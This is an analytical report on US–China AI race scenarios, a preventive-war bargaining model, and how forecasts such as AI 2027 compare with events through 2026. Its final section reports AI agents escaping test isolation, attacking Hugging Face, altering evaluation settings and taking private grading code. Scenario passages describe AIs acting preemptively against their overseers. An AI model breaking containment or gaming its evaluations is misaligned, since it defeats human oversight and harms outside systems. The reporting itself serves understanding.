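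Novelists also have a commercial reason to keep people in charge. Zweibelson writes in a note that a film about human extinction in which no one could fight back would probably be unprofitable and perhaps unwatchable. Popular fiction is therefore likely to understate the danger if machines ever fight wars too fast for people to follow.

### Fiction of 2025 and 2026

Ackerman and Stavridis finished their trilogy in May 2026 with *2084*, in which the United States and China begin as allies. Their enemies are Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, which want land in the north because climate change has ruined their own. An AI called Beginner's Mind, run from India, plans the southern alliance's whole war, including a surprise attack on the American mainland.

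In *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, the former CIA officer Joe Zacks describes how the novel's Indonesian commander changes a feint designed by the AI because he expects the enemy to see it differently. Later, information from a human spy sets off events that the AI could not have predicted, which pleased Zacks. This is a flattering picture of human judgement, but the novelist chose the outcome. A commander who overrules an AI may know something that it does not, or he may simply be wrong.

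Other recent fiction focuses less on battles between great powers. Ray Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) contrasts a Europe governed by AI with an authoritarian Federation on its eastern edge, whose president stays in power by moving his mind from body to body, according to Hachette Learning. The Taiwanese television series *Zero Day Attack* (2025) concentrates on the days before a Chinese invasion, when hacking, disinformation and infiltrators divide the island. In "Quantum Genocide", a story by the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan from *AI 2041* (2021), a grieving scientist rather than a government launches killer drones.

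### Stories written for armed forces

Some defence organisations commission fiction. In 2020 France's armed forces ministry presented its Red Team, a group of science-fiction writers and artists who imagined threats for the years 2030 to 2060. Britain's defence science laboratory published a collection of stories by Singer and Cole in 2023. Cole had joined the Atlantic Council to explore future warfare through fiction, and Singer co-founded the company Useful Fiction. They also wrote the background texts for the AFD35 wargame.

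The writers usually start from a problem the client wants people to consider, such as a new weapon or an outdated doctrine. They research the technology and put it into scenes with characters, which officers then read and discuss. An officer may remember the crew of a disabled ship long after forgetting a paragraph about supply chains. But the client chooses the problem and pays for the story, so writers commissioned by an air force are unlikely to conclude that the country needs a smaller one.

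### Who read the novels

Several senior officers in the American military told their troops to read *Ghost Fleet*, Barthelemy reported for the news agency AFP in *Book describes new Pearl Harbor attack, this time by China* (2016). Darby Stratford's review in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, *Ghost Fleet* (2016), recommended the novel's picture of insecure electronics to intelligence officers. Stavridis praised the novel as a blueprint for future wars before he published any war novels of his own.

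The later books had prominent readers too. After retiring, General Joseph Votel, who had commanded American forces in the Middle East, hosted Ackerman and Stavridis to speak about *2034* to business executives interested in national security. *WIRED* devoted its whole February 2021 issue to the novel, according to the novel's publisher, Penguin Random House. Stavridis guessed in 2024 that 300,000 or 400,000 people had read it, compared with perhaps a thousand for a good policy book.

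All this is evidence that officers pay attention to the novels, but nobody seems to have measured whether reading them changes their decisions. Reading lists would not show it, since a general who recommends *Ghost Fleet* may already be worried about Chinese chips. A staff college could test this fairly cheaply by giving half of a class the novel and the other half a dry briefing with the same facts, then asking both halves to plan for the same crisis some months later. It would be harder to find out whether stories about war make war more likely.

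A politician can also read a warning into a detail that a novel's authors hardly meant as one. *Ghost Fleet* mentions in passing that Indonesia has collapsed after a second war in Timor. In a 2017 speech to his party, Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's opposition leader and now its president, cited this as though it were an academic study's forecast that the country would break up by 2030.

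## The assumptions that decide between war, a deal and dominance

*2034* ends with cities in ruins, Aschenbrenner's essay with a coalition of democracies in charge, and Plan A with two governments regulating superintelligence together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a stand-off in which neither side dares to bid for dominance. Great powers compete for an advantage in all four works, but the works differ in their assumptions about how much a lead is worth, how quickly it grows, whether a rival can see or sabotage it, whether anyone can verify a promise, whether the AIs obey, and how many countries matter.

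Reversing each assumption in turn gives some idea of how much the ending depends on it. The altered endings are guesses, since changing one part of a scenario usually changes others.

| Assumption | A work that accepts it | Its ending if the assumption were false | A work with the opposite assumption | Its ending if that were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead is decisive | AI 2027 | China keeps its government and eventually catches up | Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues | The country behind has good reason to attack |
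| A lead grows within months | *Situational Awareness* | Democracies and China compete for decades | Plan A, where a deal slows growth | The deal collapses into a race |
| Rivals can see each other's progress | The Centre for Future Generations' "Hot war" | China sees less reason to invade, and America pulls ahead | Arnold's example of a missed Chinese breakthrough | America demands inspections or attacks |
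| Sabotage can stop a project | Hendrycks and colleagues | One country finishes, or the attacks lead to war | AI 2027 | DeepCent never gets close, and OpenBrain can afford to pause |
| Inspectors can verify a promise | Plan A | There is no deal, and the race continues | "Hot war" | Washington accepts the joint pause, and China does not invade |
| The AIs obey | *Situational Awareness* | The coalition loses control of its own AI | Barnett and Scher | An American project still risks war and tyranny, but not extinction through loss of control |
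| Only two powers matter | Zweibelson's opening story | A third country's AGI survives and dominates | *2034* | Without Russia's sabotage, the war may stay conventional |

### The preventive-war model

In his 1995 article, Fearon explained the logic of preventive war with a short model of a rising country, A, and a declining country, B. In each period, A proposes how to divide whatever they are competing for, and B either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner decides the division from then on. Fearon used only algebra, so the figures here are invented.

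B has a 40% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance once A has made a breakthrough in AI. A war, whenever it happens, reduces B's payoff by 15% of everything still at stake. If everything at stake, now and in the future, is worth 1, fighting now is worth 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B.

The period before the breakthrough carries a tenth of the total value, so A can offer B at most 0.10 then. After the breakthrough, fighting would be worth 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 to B, so A has no need to offer B anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.10 to B, and B fights before the breakthrough because it expects more than that from war.

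Both countries could do better. If A gave B a sixth of everything after the breakthrough, peace would be worth 0.10 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25 to B, the same as fighting. A would keep 0.75, which is more than the 0.60 it could expect from a war even if the fighting did it no damage. But B knows that A could take the sixth back once it had made its breakthrough. Neither country in the model misjudges the balance of power or wants war for its own sake.

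Changing one figure at a time shows what could keep the peace:

| What changes | Peace is worth | Fighting now is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.25 | War |
| The time before the breakthrough carries 0.30 of the value | 0.30 | 0.25 | Peace |
| A verified deal keeps B's later chance of winning at 35% | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28 | 0.25 | Peace |
| B thinks the breakthrough has only a 25% chance of being decisive | 0.27 | 0.25 | Peace |
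| War costs B 0.35 instead of 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Peace |

If the breakthrough turned out not to be decisive, B would keep its 40% chance, and peace would be worth 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. If B assigns probability q to a decisive breakthrough, peace is worth 0.325 − 0.225q, so B fights only if q is greater than one in three.

### How much a lead is worth

Experts' estimates of this probability differ enough to change whether the model ends in war or peace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country that alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. In the model, a leader of country B would attack if they believed this.

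Fearon would presumably give a much lower figure. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but whose nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States has not managed to make it give them up. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which strength mattered most, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country far behind in AI can still win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Even a perfect missile shield might not change this, because the weaker country could smuggle small nuclear devices across the border, as traffickers do with drugs.

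In the model, peace holds if B can expect to keep about a 32% chance of winning. If Fearon is right, B's nuclear weapons might preserve that chance without a treaty. But he also noted in 1995 that B has its own commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting after the breakthrough rather than giving in, A could not exploit its new strength, and B would not need to attack first. One terrifying way to do this would be an automatic nuclear response.

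The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a lead in AI could endanger deterrence. A LawAI commentary argues that racing to AGI is unwise in either case. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins. The second point may not persuade a government that expects to win, which might accept the danger in order to rule the world.

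Governments may also pay little attention to superintelligence until late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also makes them less careful about losing control of AI. The paper expects the risk of war to rise if a rival's AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government that had put the chance of a decisive breakthrough at 5% might then raise its estimate above one in three within weeks, leaving very little time to negotiate.

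### A late breakthrough and a slow one

Peace holds in the model when the time before the breakthrough carries 0.30 of the value, but this assumes that B decides only once. If B can reconsider, the time left before the breakthrough eventually carries only a tenth of the remaining value, and B again does better by fighting, so a delay may only postpone the war.

A gradual loss of power is safer. Suppose that B's chance of winning falls in three steps, and that each period carries a tenth of everything still at stake:

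| Period | B's chance of winning | Fighting now is worth | Peace can be worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.253 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.172 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 10% | Less than 0 | At least 0 |

B ends up just as weak as before, but it never gains by fighting. To keep the peace, A has to concede nearly everything in the first two periods. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon described, including preventive and preemptive war, share a basic mechanism. In this example, B fights if it loses power faster than A can compensate it.

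How fast a discovery changes the balance of power therefore matters more than how fast it is made. In AI 2027, both happen within months. Karl Mueller expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions. If they are right, B's position would decline gradually even after a sudden breakthrough. But a cyberweapon needs no factory, so the delay might not apply to the attacks B fears most.

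Plan A makes the change gradual by agreement, although the growing stock of chips would make a breakdown very sudden.

### What each side can see

According to the LessWrong post, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over its parades twice to make foreigners overestimate its air force. An AI company can mislead outsiders more easily, because satellite images can't show what its models can do.

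Mistakes about the present balance can make a country reject a good deal. If B's chance of winning now is 40% but B believes it is 50%, B values fighting at 0.35 and rejects the verified deal worth 0.28. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computer systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

Secrecy can also prevent war, because B has no reason to attack over a breakthrough that it does not know is coming. The outcome might then be A's dominance. Delaney doubts that China will be caught unaware, because American projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress.

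Better information helps if the truth is reassuring. If China suspected that an American company was months from superintelligence when it was years away, an inspection could prevent a war. If the suspicion was right, the same inspection might start one. The LessWrong post favours more transparency but concedes that it could backfire like this. The case for inspections is therefore much stronger when they come with a deal that limits the AI development inspectors might find.

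### Sabotage as an alternative to war

B could also try sabotage. Suppose success would preserve B's 40% chance of winning, failure would leave B with nothing after the breakthrough, and A concedes everything in the meantime. If the attempt itself did not lower B's payoff, sabotage would have to succeed two times in three to be as good as open war. If retaliation lowered B's payoff by 0.05, sabotage would have to succeed almost nine times in ten.

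Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, but B could still turn to war before the breakthrough if it found sabotage unreliable. A failed cyberattack might then be the first step in a war rather than a substitute for one.

Reliable sabotage creates a different problem if it favours whoever attacks first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if B does, and that war harms each side by the equivalent of 15% of the stake. A then needs at least 60% of the stake to leave B alone, and B needs at least 45%. These add up to more than 100%, so no division can satisfy both.

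No settlement is safe once the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined cost of war, which is 0.30 here. Fearon doubts that this has caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, leaders worried about the military advantage of striking first only late in the crisis, and they also saw political disadvantages to it. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

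Dave Friedman warns that Plan A's exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike first. The danger would be much greater if AI in those data centres ran the armies, because losing the data centres could then decide a war.

### Promises before and after the breakthrough

The verified deal in the model limits A's power, so B relies on the inspectors rather than on A's goodwill. The deal keeps the peace only if there is less than a one-in-six chance that the inspectors miss a secret project that gives A its breakthrough anyway.

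Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would base inspections on chips, as Plan A does, but he points out some gaps. A country can run a data centre on foreign soil, and it is hard to tell from outside what a chip is computing. He suggests that countries account for how they use their chips, to reduce "dark compute", the computing power whose purpose nobody can confirm. A hidden data centre would matter less if it was small and most of the world's chips were accounted for.

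How the chips are used also matters for the concessions in a deal, because some concessions make the other side stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon finds that war over such concessions can happen only if even the smallest possible one would change the military odds sharply. Countries can hand over chips a few thousand at a time, but a copy of a model's weights gives away the whole model at once, so chips would probably be easier to trade than weights.

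Promising not to abuse a lead is harder than promising not to build one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. The United States could commit to this publicly and accept a penalty for breaking the commitment. In the model, A gains a sixth of everything after the breakthrough if it breaks its promise to B, so the penalty would have to be larger than that gain. Damage to its reputation would probably not be enough, and neither would a sum of money that seems huge today if AI made the economy grow enormously.

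Spending money up front to show good faith does not solve the problem either, because an aggressive government could spend the same amount, wait for its breakthrough and then attack.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked, and a switch that automatically cuts power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. The United States could also build new weapons without the restrictions, so inspectors would have to look for those. These devices have not been invented yet, and a government facing a breakthrough next year could hardly wait for them.

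Patell and Guest are more hopeful if China is unsure what America can do or intends to do. This fits the model, in which A can prevent war without removing all of B's fear. If B thinks there is a 40% chance that A will make a decisive breakthrough and exploit it, reassurance that lowers B's estimate to 30% is enough.

### AIs with interests of their own

The model assumes that a breakthrough gives A more power. If A's AI escapes its control, A may also end up with nothing. This risk doesn't change B's decision, since B expects nothing after the breakthrough either way, but it should make A more interested in a deal. If A thought it had an even chance of losing control, the future it hoped to win would be worth only half as much.

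A might build the AI anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the AGI race, countries race even though they expect it to leave them worse off, because coming second would be worse still. For example, if the danger to everyone makes winning worth −5 and coming second −10, each country still prefers to win. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. But if an enforceable halt was worth 0 to both countries, both would prefer it to the race.

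A government's tolerance for risk therefore matters a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI, much as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communist rule.

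The model also leaves out AIs that bargain for themselves, as they do in both endings of AI 2027 and in Veld's scenario. An AI enforces the deals in those scenarios, so under a deal like that A could not take back its concessions after the breakthrough.

People and AIs could also have a commitment problem with each other. Rendall and colleagues describe a case where people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might then have a reason to act first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 acts first.

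### Third powers, politics and accidents

A third power can prevent a war between A and B. If fighting would leave B too weak to resist a hostile neighbour, war costs B more, and once that cost exceeds 0.30, war is no longer worth starting. A third power can also cause a war, as Russia helps to do in *2034*, or bring one closer, as Iran does in Veld's story. Barnett and Scher expect that under light regulation, companies will release very capable models openly. Many more countries and groups could then affect the outcome, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would settle much less.

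The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but domestic politics also affects what countries do. In AI 2027, the officials who vote on whether to slow the project down stand to lose a lot of power if they do, so they might choose to race even if a pause would be better for their country. Plan A depends on who wins an American presidential election. Country B also has to worry about country A's future leaders, a problem that Patell and Guest call a type shift. If each new president had a 20% chance of abandoning a deal, the deal would have a 41% chance of surviving four presidents.

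Accidents are central to the Hoover Institution's game about a Taiwan crisis, to RAND's game about machine speed and to two of the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's tournament. Fearon's model leaves out accidental attacks, but one could still change B's decision. Suppose B puts the chance of a decisive breakthrough at 30% and therefore stays at peace. An American AI weapon then sinks one of B's ships, and the weapon's speed and accuracy convince B's leaders that the chance is 40%. They would now attack, even if they fully believed the sinking was an accident.

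## How the scenarios compare with events up to December 2026

*AI 2027* dated its predictions, and some can now be graded. Its technical forecasts have mostly come true, though somewhat late. Its political forecasts are harder to grade because most of those that lead towards war are about 2027 or later.

### How fast AI has advanced

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, was the first to grade it. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

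The pace of events relative to a scenario is roughly the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time the change took. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, so its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion.

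The overall figure depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project averaged across categories instead, so that compute would not dominate, and got 58–66%.

One of the most important measures, the time horizon, gives different results depending on which version of the AI 2027 forecast it is compared with. The time horizon is the length of coding task that a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, it was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the forecast and 0.66 times the pace of another. The lower figure is based on the graph that the team originally published, which contained an error.

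The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also lowered the score. One of the forecasters explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up as of April 2025. The forecast had started from too high a figure, so actual progress looked slow even where growth since then was respectable.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%, with about 75% as its working figure. But it had also stopped grading the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in which predictions it graded.

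### How the authors changed their minds

At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. The AI Futures Project expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, which would push it back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts for an "automated coder" later and then earlier. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount, because time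 horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half and the newest coding agents had impressed them both.

In August they added a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The method tracks the gain above normal speed, which would have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until about May 2028. If each doubling took three and a half months, the date would be half a year earlier, in November 2027, so the method gives only a rough date.

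METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Although the two figures measure different things, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, they are close enough to suggest that the scenario's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, has started to work.

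### What other graders found

An independent tracker, maintained by one person in Hamburg, follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the total, but 87% of the 31 with a clear grade. Most of the forecast capabilities arrived later than predicted, while several security risks arrived earlier. For example, AI 2027 predicted a model with outstanding hacking skills in early 2027, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in April 2026.

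*Situational Awareness* has a similar record. A scorecard published two years after the essay graded eight of its forecasts in mid-2026:

| Grade | Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts |
|---|---|
| On track | Models overtake college graduates at much knowledge work; compute and algorithms keep improving at the rate he gave; investment soars |
| Wrong | Freely available models fade, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead |
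| Open | AGI by 2027; a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion; a decisive advantage from superintelligence |

The forecast graded wrong is the one that matters most for war. Chinese models, some of them free to download, were only about three to six months behind the best American ones. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down American labs to keep a long lead, but secrecy would gain much less time if rivals could produce nearly equal models within half a year. The grade is open to dispute, because the best models are still proprietary and six months could be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

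Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake from AI 2027 and underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, even though superforecasters have excellent records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

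AI advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that most median forecasts in a survey about the end of 2025 were close. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Forecasters could apparently follow the trend for one year but did not expect it to continue for two.

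AI advanced more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, but faster than most experts predicted. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue figures were even too low. In the scenario, the largest company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while in reality Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

### Kokotajlo's earlier forecast

Kokotajlo first became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the scenario for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

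In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviews Daniel Kokotajlo and goes through his scenario year by year. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, and that groups of AI agents would then work together. He also expected that training runs would cost over $100 million and that AI assistants would become really useful in 2026.

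He was much less accurate about society. He expected AI propaganda to flourish and the internet to split into separate systems for different political camps, and he now says he was probably wrong about this overall. He predicted that the American restrictions on chip sales to China would come in 2024, but they came in 2022. He also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories.

When Collier asked how much this record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario extends fewer years ahead but covers more technological change, including an intelligence explosion. It also depends far more on what governments do, and his forecasts have been less reliable about politics than about technology.

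### The political predictions, claim by claim

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December, finds the same pattern in both scenarios. The technical forecasts largely held up, while the political ones mostly did not. For *AI 2027*, though, the evidence on politics is still thin:

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | Events by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
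| The Pentagon hires the leading AI company directly | Early 2026 | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 | Happened |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | The gap is roughly three to six months | Happened |
| China merges its AI projects and pools their compute | Mid-2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete | Not happened |
| China steals the leading American model's weights | February 2027 | The date has not arrived | Not yet due |
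| Washington takes control of the labs' work or compute | 2027 or 2028 | It has threatened a company but taken over none | Not yet due |
| Both countries move forces around Taiwan because of AI | Early 2027 | The date has not arrived | Not yet due |
| China invades Taiwan | Late 2026 in Yitzi's version, August 2028 in "Hot war" | China has not invaded | Not happened in the first, not yet due in the second |
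| The two countries sabotage each other's AI projects | From 2027 | The date has not arrived, and covert attacks may stay secret | Not yet due |
| Washington refuses a Chinese offer to limit AI | Late 2027 | The two governments have begun to talk about AI | Not yet due |

The clearest political error in AI 2027 so far is its merger of Chinese AI companies, which has not happened. In the scenario, the merger gives a group led by DeepCent almost half of China's AI compute, which helps make DeepCent a serious rival to OpenBrain. FutureSearch called China "noticeably absent" from the events of the scenario's first year and lowered its estimate of China's role in what comes next. This revision may go too far, because a government could quietly prepare a merger or a theft of model weights for years.

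The merger may also just be late. If politics moved at the same pace as technology, every date in *AI 2027* would stretch:

| Event in *AI 2027* | Original date | At 90% of the pace | At 70% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| China centralises AI | July 2026 | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| China steals the weights | February 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| OpenBrain's committee votes | October 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 |
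| China considers war | December 2027 | March 2028 | January 2029 |

The table counts from April 2025, when the scenario came out. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the merger would be due in December 2026. This is the most generous reading of the prediction, and it holds only if Chinese leaders respond to the abilities of AI models. If they respond mainly to elections, budgets or chip prices, slower progress in AI would not explain a late merger.

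*AI 2027* also predicted that one American company would lead its domestic competitors by three to nine months. The AI Futures Project estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. Veld's scenario, in which three American companies are within a month of each other, looks more realistic on this point. A government that wanted to pool its country's compute would have to choose between several nearly equal companies, which would presumably be harder than backing a clear leader.

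Washington's conflict with Anthropic came earlier than *AI 2027* predicted and took a different form. FutureSearch recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its safeguards, whereas the White House in *AI 2027* considers using the act to pool compute. A federal judge blocked the designation, a kind of obstacle that hardly appears in the scenario. OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused.

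### The summits of September and November

In most of the race scenarios, the US and Chinese governments talk too late or only when one is desperate. The real governments started earlier. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

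Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

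It would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would not have prevented the accidents in the Hoover Institution's game, where a weapon fired at the wrong ship even though people remained involved. It also does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

*AI 2027* predicts that Washington would refuse if China asked for a treaty to pause AI development while America was clearly winning. Nobody has publicly made the White House such an offer, so the summits don't disprove the prediction. They do make another part of the story less likely, in which the two sides have to build a diplomatic relationship about AI in the last few months before superintelligence.

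### A false report about a Chinese ship

The closest American forces are known to have come to a clash with China because of AI was in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, and it had nothing to do with a race for superintelligence. A report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

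Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made it look reliable. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the intelligence and called off the operation.

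One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which commands American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

Even if the boarding had gone ahead, war would probably not have been the most likely result. In 1993 the United States wrongly suspected the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious but did not fight. The 2026 operation would have been more dangerous, because armed Americans would have been boarding a ship in the middle of a war, whereas China had agreed to the search of the *Yinhe*.

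Military games about AI mostly explore the danger of weapons that fire too fast for people to stop them. In this case people had time to intervene, and one of them introduced the error by trusting a chatbot. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have helped, because that human would have relied on false information. The operation stopped because somebody checked the evidence behind the report. Schuler notes that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

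### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates, and that customers had to move their work to other regions. Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). In July Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub again with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's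 main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

One scenario, Veld's story, came close to the real attack. It was published about two months beforehand and was right about the attacker, the weapon and one of the countries hit. But the fictional attack happens in December 2027 and is meant to stop American AI from advancing, whereas the real one was part of an ordinary war.

The damage partly supports the argument for deterrence by sabotage. Cheap drones disabled large data centres for more than six months, about as long as the gap between the best American and Chinese models. But Amazon's customers could move their work elsewhere, and so could an AI company with spare compute.

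The attack provides much less evidence about escalation. Iran was already under bombardment, so it had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace would. China would have to start a war with a nuclear power to carry out a similar attack in Virginia.

### AI agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the case in August and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed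 that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

A milder warning came in April, when Anthropic's researchers told Mythos to try to escape from a restricted environment. According to FutureSearch, it combined four vulnerabilities, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. The agents in July went much further, attacking Hugging Face without being told to.

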